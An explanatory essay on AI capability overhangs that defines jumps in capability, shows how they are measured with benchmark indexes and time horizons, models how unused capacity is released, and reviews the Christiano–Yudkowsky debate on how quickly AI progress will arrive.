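# When an AI Overhang Produces a Sudden Jump in Capability

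## What an overhang is and what counts as a jump

An overhang in artificial intelligence (AI) exists when some input to AI could support much more capability than current systems get from it. Forecasters care about overhangs because developers can start using the spare capacity quickly. If a laboratory works out how to exploit existing chips or data, nobody has to wait for new factories, and AI systems might improve more in a month than they had in the previous several years. They might also improve only somewhat faster for a while.

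The capability of a modern AI system depends on chips, the money to buy and power them, training data, and algorithms, meaning the system's design and the methods by which it learns. After training, developers can also vary how much computing power the system uses for each answer, and many systems do better when they work through a problem at length before replying.

Any of these can lie idle while another limits the result. For example, a bakery might have four ovens but only one baker, who can shape enough dough to fill one oven, or 100 loaves a day. A second baker would double the output, but a fifth oven would add nothing. The baker's labour is the binding constraint, which is the input that currently limits the result, so that more of the other inputs adds little. The three unused ovens are an overhang. Its slack is the output that the unused capacity would add if used, here 300 loaves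 a day. The release is the event or process that starts to bring the slack into use, in this case hiring. If the owner hires three bakers on Monday, output rises overnight from 100 loaves a day to 400. Hiring one baker a year would spread the same increase over three smaller steps, so the size of an overhang does not determine how suddenly output will rise.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, describes two kinds of overhang. In a hardware overhang, there is enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems, but nobody has written the software yet. The earliest overhang arguments were about this case. In a data overhang, there is plenty of data that current algorithms cannot use well. The same reasoning applies to a known algorithm that nobody has tried at full scale, or a trained model that would do better with more computing power per answer. Unused capacity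 in AI is hard to measure, because nobody knows how much capability the idle chips would support until somebody finds the missing method.

### Speed and continuity

Suppose a capability score rises from 10 to 100 in a year. It might climb by 7.5 points every month, or it might stay at 10 until December and then jump to 100. The average speed is the same, but observers see systems with intermediate scores, such as 25, 40 and 70, only in the first case. CeSIA points out that very fast progress can be continuous if it follows a pattern that people could have predicted, and that slow progress can contain surprising breakthroughs.

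A jump is a gain far above what the earlier trend predicted that appears between one observation and the next. For people outside the laboratories, each observation is usually the release of a new model. Fast catch-up is also well above trend, but it passes through visible intermediate stages. It gives developers and governments more warning because they can test their safety measures on intermediate systems that a jump would not produce.

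### Measuring a jump in years of progress

"Far above" needs a number. The research group AI Impacts supplied one when it went looking for abrupt progress in 38 technological trends, from ship sizes to superconductors, to learn what to expect of AI. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes to this:

size of jump, in years = (new value − value the old trend predicted for that date) ÷ old trend's yearly gain

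In the group's example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. On the old trend, the record would now be 610. A new development reaches 800, which is 190 units higher, so the jump is 190 ÷ 2 = 95 years of progress at the old rate. If the old trend was exponential, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump "moderate" if it equals ten to a hundred years of progress and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. Ten events in the project's records were clearly large.

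The formula subtracts the years that actually passed, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in one day, the jump is zero. The release of an overhang that built up during a stall therefore does not count as a jump if it only returns capability to the old trend line, however sudden it feels.

The result also depends on how the researchers modelled the old trend. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly showed something else, and leaned towards the exponential when in doubt. They called a jump "robust" only when they judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough to depart from. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, depending on the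 measure of size.

### Two scales for AI capability

Applying any such formula to AI requires a scale that works for years. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, models reach the top of most single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) within one to three years. To get a longer-lasting scale, Epoch AI combines benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which included 41 of them as of mid-2026.

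The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Many models have taken more than one benchmark, and these overlaps show which benchmarks are harder. A statistical model then gives every AI model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores under the rule

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fixed the units by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The absolute numbers have no meaning, but Epoch intends equal gaps to be equally impressive, so going from 100 to 110 is as large an advance as going from 140 to 150. This depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and would stretch some gaps and shrink others.

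METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI model itself works. A model doesn't necessarily succeed half the time on every task of that length. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

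*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When the ECI was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

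Both scales are weighted towards work that a computer can mark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two models at the top of the ECI real tasks from Epoch's office, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Calendar years and release steps

A bar of ten years' progress makes sense for a slow field, but AI moves too fast for it. If ships grow by 1% a year, ten years of progress is about 10%, and a shipyard could achieve that with a single new ship. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, while the weakest and strongest models in Epoch's table, which starts in 2023, are only 108 points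 apart. On the time horizon, ten years at one doubling every seven months is 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. A jump of that size would raise o3's time horizon from 110 minutes to over a century of full-time human work.

The ten-year threshold excludes events that people in the field remember as breakthroughs. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom, was not a ten-year jump, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

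A more useful way to judge a jump in AI is to compare it with the usual gain from one record-setting model to the next. Epoch's table lists 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, typically about 2 points apart. The largest gain was 6 points, about three times the usual, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1 at the end of 2024. By the AI Impacts formula, o1 arrived less than a year early if the trend is the 6 points a year that older, non-reasoning models gained.

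This yardstick has two weaknesses. Steps shrink when companies release small updates often and grow when a company holds a model back, so a large step is weak evidence of a jump unless it also exceeds the gain the trend predicts for the time between releases. Measurement error is also large, with Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro running from 159 to 165, three times the size of a usual step. A gain of 3 or 4 points could be noise, but a gain of 10 or more in a single release would be hard to explain that way.

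AI progress has clearly sped up in recent years. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Greenblatt had thought a much bigger leap was possible because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, but saw no very large jumps.

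### How the scale can create or hide a jump

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for it, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. That update added more hours to the time horizon than all earlier AI progress had. Horizons had taken nearly seven years to grow from a few seconds to 5 hours, so on a straight-line trend Opus 4.6 arrived between nine and ten years early, close to the lower AI Impacts bar. On an exponential trend that doubles every seven months, the gain is about one and a quarter doublings, and the model arrived roughly six months early. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 155, the same as GPT-5.2 Pro in December, so the frontier did not move.

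A straight line is plainly the wrong trend for a quantity that has been doubling for years, so the nine-year figure deserves no weight. The six-month figure is also shaky, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but that the horizons of individual models were much less robust. Errors in those horizons can undermine a claimed jump, which rests on a single point, even when they leave the trend intact.

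The scale is not even when counted in doublings, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that improved at a steady rate would seem to jump through the easier range.

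Pass rates distort more strongly. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on benchmark design, explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to ability near that level and almost blind elsewhere. The rule behind the ECI makes this easy to see. Take four models, each better than the last by the same amount, and give them one test with a steep slope (a = 3) and one with a shallow slope (a = 0.5):

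| Model | Capability minus difficulty | Questions of similar difficulty | Questions of mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.5 | 1% | 32% |
| Second | −0.5 | 18% | 44% |
| Third | +0.5 | 82% | 56% |
| Fourth | +1.5 | 99% | 68% |

Anyone who saw only the steep test would report a breakthrough between the second and third models. They would also miss a real jump beyond the fourth, because even a model ten times further ahead could score at most one percentage point higher.

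A broad index can also hide a jump by averaging it with everything else. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 166 on the ECI. Epoch's trend line reaches 166 in September 2026, so the model looks ordinary on that index. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the narrower ability to do tasks without writing out any reasoning first, and roughly estimated a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-6 Astra reached that level years earlier than the same researchers had expected. Working from data up to April 2026, they had predicted that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

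## A simple model of how unused capacity is released

Whether slack produces a jump or a fast catch-up depends on how quickly developers use it and how often anybody measures the result. A small model can put numbers on this. It needs a scale on which the ordinary trend is roughly a straight line, such as the ECI, and four quantities:

- g, the ordinary rate of progress, in points a year
- s, the slack, in points of capability
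- τ (tau), the time the release takes, in years
- Δ (delta), the time between one observation and the next, in years

If developers use the slack at an even pace, then

growth during the release = g + s/τ

Between two observations the ordinary trend adds gΔ points, and anything beyond that is a surprise. When the release takes longer than the gap between observations, only a fraction Δ/τ of the slack can arrive within one gap. When it is shorter, all of the slack can. Therefore

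largest surprise, in points = s × (the smaller of 1 and Δ/τ)

Dividing by g turns the surprise into years of progress.

This example assumes g = 15, the yearly rate that Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports for after April 2024. It also assumes that the slack is 10 points, half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and that observers see a new system every three months.

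| Time the release takes | Growth during release, points a year | Largest surprise, points | Largest surprise, months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 year | 25 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 months | 35 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 months | 55 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 month | 135 | 10 | 8 |

Capability rises by 3.75 points in an ordinary quarter, 5 points in a quarter during a two-year release, and up to 13.75 points in a quarter with a one-month release. Shortening the release below three months doesn't make the largest possible surprise any bigger, because all the slack can already be released between two quarterly observations. A one-month release has a one-in-three chance of straddling an observation, which splits the surprise into two smaller ones.

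Three months is a long gap by recent standards. The record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table came 53 days apart on average, and the longest gap was 104 days.

A surprise also has to stand out from ordinary scatter. Epoch AI calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten, and in June 2026 that range reached about 5 points above the trend line. With quarterly observations, 10 points of slack would have to be released within about six months to stand out in a single model. Less than 5 points of slack would probably go unnoticed however fast it was released. If the 10 points were released over two years, the change would still become visible after a year, when the frontier would be 5 points above the old trend line, but people would have seen it rise gradually.

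### How slack builds up

Slack grows for as long as the idle input keeps improving and nobody uses the improvement. If each year of improvement would be worth a points in use, then after T idle years

s = aT

With a = 5, two idle years produce the 10 points in the table. If developers then release all the unused capacity at once, each year of waiting adds four months to the jump (5 ÷ 15 of a year). If they had used each improvement as it arrived, no unused capacity would have built up, and the 5 points a year would have been part of the trend.

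The best-known version of this argument concerns a halt to AI development. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, and when the ban ends, capability grows extremely fast, or perhaps jumps, until it returns to its previous trend.

Progress would return to the old trend only if the idle input had been responsible for all the earlier gains. Suppose hardware had contributed 5 of the 15 points a year, and the ban stopped the work behind the other 10. After five years developers would have missed 75 points and accumulated 25 points of slack, so using all of it would leave them 50 points below the old trend. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* likewise argues that a path with a pause always has less potential progress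 than one without. The 25 points could still arrive suddenly, and people used to five years of standstill would find that alarming.

### What happens when the slack runs out

Once developers have used all the slack, the term s/τ disappears and growth returns to g. In the one-year release above, progress drops from 25 points a year to 15, a fall of 40%, even though nothing has gone wrong. The frontier stays 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been, which keeps it eight months ahead.

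Reasoning models offered a chance to observe this. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* noted that OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much computing power as o1, apparently counting only the reinforcement learning stage, and had released it four months after o1. That stage still used far less computing power than the largest training runs, so developers could expand it quickly using chips they already had. Once it caught up with the largest runs, it could grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year. If the largest runs had used 1,000 times as much computing power and reasoning training had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have caught up in about 15 months, and its yearly growth would then have fallen from 1,000-fold to fourfold.

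Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that the gap was much smaller. It estimated that o3's reinforcement learning used roughly as much computing power as GPT-4's pretraining, which left room for about 30 times more, or one and a half tenfold steps. The step from o1 to o3 added 4.4 points on the ECI, including any gain from better algorithms. At that rate, the remaining slack was worth at most 6 or 7 points.

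The ECI provides a rough check. The older, non-reasoning trend would have added about 9 points between o3 in April 2025 and September 2026. With all the slack used as well, the frontier should have risen by about 16 points. It rose by 19, to the score of 166 that Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra. The extra 3 points are within the error of such scores, but the frontier also showed no clear slowdown along the way. Developers may have had more slack than Redwood Research thought, or replenished it by buying chips and improving their methods. The slowdown may also still be to come.

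Growth can also fall below the earlier trend if that trend depended on using up a stock. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that recent AI progress has depended on such stocks. When ChatGPT appeared, the world already had a huge semiconductor industry whose factories could switch to AI chips, along with vast amounts of digital text. But factories can only switch once, and Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will take 69% of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2027. Going from 69% to 100% would increase AI's share by only about 45%.

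Redwood Research breaks the yearly growth of training compute, about 3.5-fold, into 2.6-fold growth in spending and 1.35-fold growth in computing power per dollar. It adds a 4.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms, so effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. If spending stopped growing and everything else continued, effective compute would grow about 6-fold a year. If each doubling of effective compute is worth the same number of points, a rough estimate is that a trend of 15 points a year would fall to about 10.

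Algorithmic progress might slow too, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models time horizon growth as proportional to compute growth. If the same were true of the ECI, its trend would fall below 4 points a year. Redwood Research expects AI progress to slow two or three years after compute growth does, so a chip shortage in one year may not affect that year's models.

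### A step up or a steeper slope

A one-time release raises the level of capability without changing the later rate of progress. With a lasting increase in that rate, the lead over the old trend keeps growing, so the rate matters much more for forecasts more than a year or two ahead.

Reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump in capability and faster growth afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later models. On three of the measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, the best fit was a pair of separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning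 tasks in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted.

When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Epoch AI's two ECI trend lines were 4.7 points apart, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The new line rises roughly 8 points a year faster than the old one, so within about seven months the faster growth had added more to the gap than the initial step.

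The steeper slope could still come from a release that hasn't finished. Two years at 8 extra points a year would require 16 points of slack, and until the slack ran out, the data would look the same as under a permanent acceleration. Telling the two explanations apart requires finding out what is driving the extra growth and whether it can continue.

The timing of the change is also uncertain. An analysis of METR's time horizons in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the most likely break in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. Earlier use of reinforcement learning might explain this, since some people suspected it was behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unusual skill at software.

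A single step can also look like a steeper slope when there are few observations. Suppose 10 points of slack are released at once on a trend of 15 points a year. Measuring the new slope from the last quarterly observation before the step to the first one after it gives 13.75 points in three months, or 55 a year. Starting one observation earlier gives 17.5 points in six months, or 35 a year. The estimate keeps falling as the period gets longer, while a true change of slope would give a stable estimate.

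Anthropic's analysis of its own models up to Claude Mythos Preview shows some of this sensitivity. According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the slope after the break is 67 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.6, 29 if it is one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, and 30 if it is earlier still, at Sonnet 4.5. A step alone would have produced a slope lower than 30 with the break at Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's progress had probably also sped up, to about twice its earlier rate.

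That faster rate may come from the same release happening at a second company. In a November 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company's progress was close to linear before and after. The frontier followed OpenAI first and Anthropic later, so it did not speed up fourfold. On this reading, both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart.

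### What a mechanism has to change

Any explanation of how an overhang could cause a jump has to involve at least one of the model's quantities. The jump can't be larger than the slack, so with g = 15, even a one-year jump would need 15 points of slack.

How quickly unused capacity is released depends on what developers have to do to reach it. Capacity that takes money to reach is usually released slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold expansion would therefore cost at least $10 trillion, and investors who are unsure of the returns won't pay that at once. Developers can move faster when they already own the chips, as the four months between o1 and o3 suggest. Even then, some steps must happen in sequence, and extra effort cannot shorten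 them much.

The release also needs a trigger, and slack builds up until there is one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier forecasting model with a "wakeup time", when impressive demonstrations persuade investors to put much more money into AI. A later wakeup lengthens T and so increases s.

Finally, some people observe a model's progress more often than others. A laboratory that tests its model every week during a one-month release would see about 2.3 points of extra progress each time. The public, which has access only to the finished product, would see all 10 points at once. Poor tests have a similar effect to infrequent ones. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

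The model assumes an even release, although developers will probably take the easiest gains first. If the remaining slack halved every six months, about 94% would be gone after two years, much as in the slowest case in the table, but the first quarter would bring 2.9 points of surprise instead of 1.25. The model also treats g as fixed, so it has no feedback from AI to AI research, and it ignores the steps between model generations. It adds the slack to the trend as if the two were independent, although using one idle input often exposes a shortage of another. It also counts every point as equally important, but a release that is small on the index could matter a great deal if it carried a model past the level needed for some dangerous or valuable task.

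## The market argument that unused capacity is taken up gradually

Developers decide how fast to use an overhang, and most respond to money. If idle chips or an untried method could make a better product, a developer can profit by using them before a rival does. *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), builds the best-known argument for gradual AI progress on this incentive. The argument is about AI in general, but it applies directly to overhangs.

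### A slightly worse version comes first

According to this argument, a slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the full system, so people can build it earlier. If the full system would be enormously valuable, the slightly worse one should be very valuable too, and someone will pay for it as soon as it becomes possible. The same reasoning applies to each earlier, slightly worse version, back to products already on sale. By the time anyone can build the full system, customers will have been paying for slightly worse ones for years.

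Christiano turned this into a forecast about the world economy, which now takes about 25 years to double. He expects output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

A passage in the essay Yudkowsky and Christiano later argued over makes the argument in financial terms. If someone can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising $X/2 six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of "absurd profits".

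A little algebra shows what this requires. Say the strong system would earn V a year, and the weaker one a fraction f of that. In the worst case the strong system makes the weaker one worthless on arrival, so the weaker one has half a year to earn back its cost of X/2. It pays if

f × V × ½ > X/2, or f > X/V

If the strong system would earn ten times its cost every year, the weaker one needs to earn only a tenth as much. But this condition is about earnings, and Yudkowsky pointed out that rival sellers may earn much less than the value they create. If price competition left the owner of the weaker system with a fifth of what a monopolist would make, that system would have to be half as valuable as the strong one to earn that tenth.

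Competition keeps unused capacity small by shortening the time that improvements sit idle. If an idle input improves by 5 points a year and rivals use each improvement within three months, unused capacity never exceeds 1.25 points. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares an overhang to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. Sales would jump as soon as the company opened one, but a chief executive who cared about profit would not have waited years to do so.

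### What the argument assumes

The bakery with one baker and four ovens shows what has to be true for this to work. Its owner will hire bakers one by one, as soon as each is worth the wage, if five conditions hold:

- People can see the slack and estimate its worth. The owner knows that the ovens work and that the extra bread would sell.
- Partial use brings partial reward. The second baker's 100 loaves earn money even if nobody ever hires a third.
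- Developers can use the slack in small steps. Bakers are available singly, not only in teams of three.
- Many actors can reach it. If this owner dawdles, a competitor can rent the ovens.
- Money and equipment move quickly. The owner can borrow the first month's wages.

Even when all five hold, the argument covers only unused capacity that somebody could have used earlier. A discovery can create unused capacity all at once, by letting chips that were already fully employed do much more. Competition then makes the change more sudden instead of more gradual, because rivals rush to apply the discovery. In the same way, a share price jumps when important news arrives if everyone in the market reacts at once.

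So the argument also depends on discoveries being small. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expects this because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. A struggling project might improve suddenly when its programmers learn a standard technique, but the leading projects already use it. He also expects new approaches to start out worse than the established ones and overtake them later.

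### Why some slack survives competition

Economists have studied a similar problem in financial markets, where the unused resource is information. A market is efficient if prices already reflect what people know, so that nobody can profit by trading on it. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that no market can be perfectly efficient when information is costly (*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, 1980). If prices already reflected everything, traders would earn nothing from research, so they would stop doing it, and prices would stop reflecting what research finds. Some mispricing therefore has to remain, enough for traders to earn back what they spend on research.

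The same holds for AI methods. Suppose a full-scale test of a promising idea costs $50 million and has one chance in ten of success. A developer will run it only if success would be worth more than $500 million, so ideas that would earn less stay untested even in a highly competitive industry. Competition therefore limits only how much an untested idea could earn its developer. A method that rivals could copy within weeks might earn its finder very little and still greatly improve everyone's models.

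Other slack survives because the people who see it cannot act on it. Arbitrage means profiting from a wrong price, and Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, observed that professionals mostly do it with other people's money. If the pricing error grows before it shrinks, clients see losses and withdraw their funds just when the opportunity is largest. Likewise, a laboratory that believes in an unproven method has to persuade investors who cannot judge it, and one disappointing early model may end the funding.

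Investors also wait for one another. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models investors who can learn from what the others do, so each would like someone else to go first. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Synchronization Risk and Delayed Arbitrage* (2002), traders know that a price is wrong, but none is big enough to correct it alone. They hold back until they expect enough others to act, so the error can persist long after many people have noticed it. Unused capacity that persists in this way is especially relevant to jumps, because everyone can stop waiting at about the same time.

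Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that AI could improve extremely fast, used financial markets as evidence in a September 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra. He said prices were falling sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. Markets had also reacted late to Covid and to bad mortgages. If markets open to anyone with a brokerage account react late, he saw no reason to expect investment in AI, which has much higher barriers to entry, to be early and smooth. Evergrande was a poor example, because the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% over those few days, as Christiano pointed out, and Yudkowsky agreed that a move of about 2% was close to noise. Covid and the mortgage crisis are better examples, and they show that large markets can overlook something important for weeks or years.

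### Nineteen of twenty insights

Yudkowsky's central objection is that a slightly worse design may produce a much worse result. He told Christiano that a predecessor with 19 of the 20 key insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. He could find no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no forerunner of Amazon with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, added only a little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go.

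Bitcoin is weaker evidence for sudden jumps than it looks. It had no close predecessor, but its economic effect was almost nothing at first and took years to grow. As Astral Codex Ten notes, cryptocurrency in 2010 was still small and hard to use. Christiano expects innovations to follow this pattern, and said the same of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered. Amazon's market value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on Amazon having beaten its rivals, and a near-copy could have almost the same technology but almost none of the value.

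AlphaGo is a counterexample to smooth progress, and Christiano's estimate of its size grew during his discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. The figures he gave put AlphaGo's successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. He lowered this to about ten years to account for extra hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates gaps at the top. Ten years just meets the threshold AI Impacts set for a moderate jump.

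His explanation was that hardly anyone had been trying. Individual programmers or small groups had written most Go programs, and then a large laboratory arrived with a team and a lot of computing power. In a later exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed two rules that Christiano regards as typically true. The first is that giant leaps are rare when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and the second is that many people usually work on a problem that is worth a lot of money. Together, these rules imply jumps in neglected areas and steady progress in valuable ones.

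### Where the crowd is looking

The argument then depends on what counts as an area. Yudkowsky told Christiano that companies were already investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but only one mid-sized team, using a big company's chips, was building a system like it. Similarly, early aviation was a tiny part of spending on transport. He objected that the market argument assumes a world without secrets, in which everyone already knows which path leads to powerful AI and how profitable it will be. If that assumption is wrong, someone could spend $1 billion on the right path before anybody else had spent $100 million on it, even while the industry spent trillions elsewhere.

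Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that his own view depends on powerful AI coming from the mainstream. He ranked research areas from least to most crowded, starting with learning Atari games with very little practice, then language modelling in 2016, then language modelling and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale, to be in an area far more crowded than any of these.

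The Atari example came from EfficientZero, a program published in 2021 that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought at first that it flatly contradicted Christiano's view. By one estimate, it needed a quarter as much practice as an earlier DeepMind program to reach the same level. Christiano answered that the previous two years had brought gains of roughly fourfold and twofold, that few people were working on the problem, and that DeepMind's program had not been the best at it. He said it would count against his view if a clever insight in an uncrowded field led to a big commercial application of AI. He would have been really surprised if EfficientZero's tricks had turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

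This makes the theory testable, but it cannot rule out an undiscovered method. In another part of the conversation among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger imagined an algorithm, quite different from current ones, that could do science as well as people without enormous computing power. Data on investment cannot settle whether such an algorithm exists, because that is a fact about the physical world. Such a method might also violate the assumption about partial rewards. In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, Steven Byrnes argues that for some new kinds of AI, becoming "relevant at all" would be only slightly easier than reaching superintelligence.

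Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that there would be rewards for partial progress. He thought much of the economy rejects modest improvements. For example, a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is worth almost nothing if regulators won't allow it on the road. Cotra replied that large gains could come from industries with few such barriers, including software, chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Her reply has held up well, since software became one of the largest commercial uses of AI and companies pay for coding models that still make many mistakes.

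Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a forecast on which they disagreed, since both expected most trends to continue for now. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. In the comments on their debate, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had considered this outcome twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should shift the odds between their views by a factor of two in Yudkowsky's favor. That is modest evidence, and it comes from a field in which, as Christiano said at the time, little money had been spent.

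### Ten million times more computing power

A commenter on the debate used the market argument's own reasoning against it. Suppose that known methods would produce transformative AI if developers had seven orders of magnitude more computing power, or ten million times as much. An efficient industry would already be racing to build it, because the methods would be widely known and the result would be worth trillions of dollars a year. By the rough figure Christiano gave Yudkowsky, the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development in 2021, so if the premise about computing power was right, the industry was not efficient.

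The market objection fails at seven orders of magnitude because of cost alone. Scaling up a $5 million training run ten million times would have cost $50 trillion, about half the world's yearly output, so investors were not overlooking an affordable project. Scaling it up by three or four orders of magnitude would have cost $5 billion to $50 billion. Large technology companies could have paid that in 2021 if they had been confident of the result. That none did would suggest either that the methods were not good enough or that the companies did not recognize what their methods could do.

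Costs also fall while investors wait. If effective compute grows about 16-fold a year, as Redwood Research estimates, developers gain seven orders of magnitude in just under six years. If that pace had held since 2021, the gap that looked absurdly large during the debate would close in 2027 without a sudden leap in spending.

The same commenter noticed that gradual progress conflicts with early arrival. If AI matched people at everything in 2030, Christiano's forecast would require world output to double between about 2025 and 2028. In 2026 output is growing at around 3% a year, not the 19% this would require. One can conclude either that such AI is further off or that it will arrive with less economic warning than Christiano expected. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a sudden, total upheaval as early as 2025 would have proved his prediction wrong.

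However, economic output can grow slowly while AI capability rises steadily, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new tool. Weak growth therefore does not show that unused capacity is accumulating. If transformative AI did come soon, the economic forecast would be wrong, but the narrower claim that developers use capacity as it becomes available could still be right.

### How well the assumptions hold in 2026

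Money for AI is no longer scarce. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned well over half a trillion dollars of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. That total includes buildings and chips as well as research, so it is not directly comparable with the $10 billion of 2021. Even so, general-purpose language models are now clearly a crowded field by Christiano's standard. He told Yudkowsky that pulling ahead would be hard, though still possible, once rivals were investing hundreds of billions.

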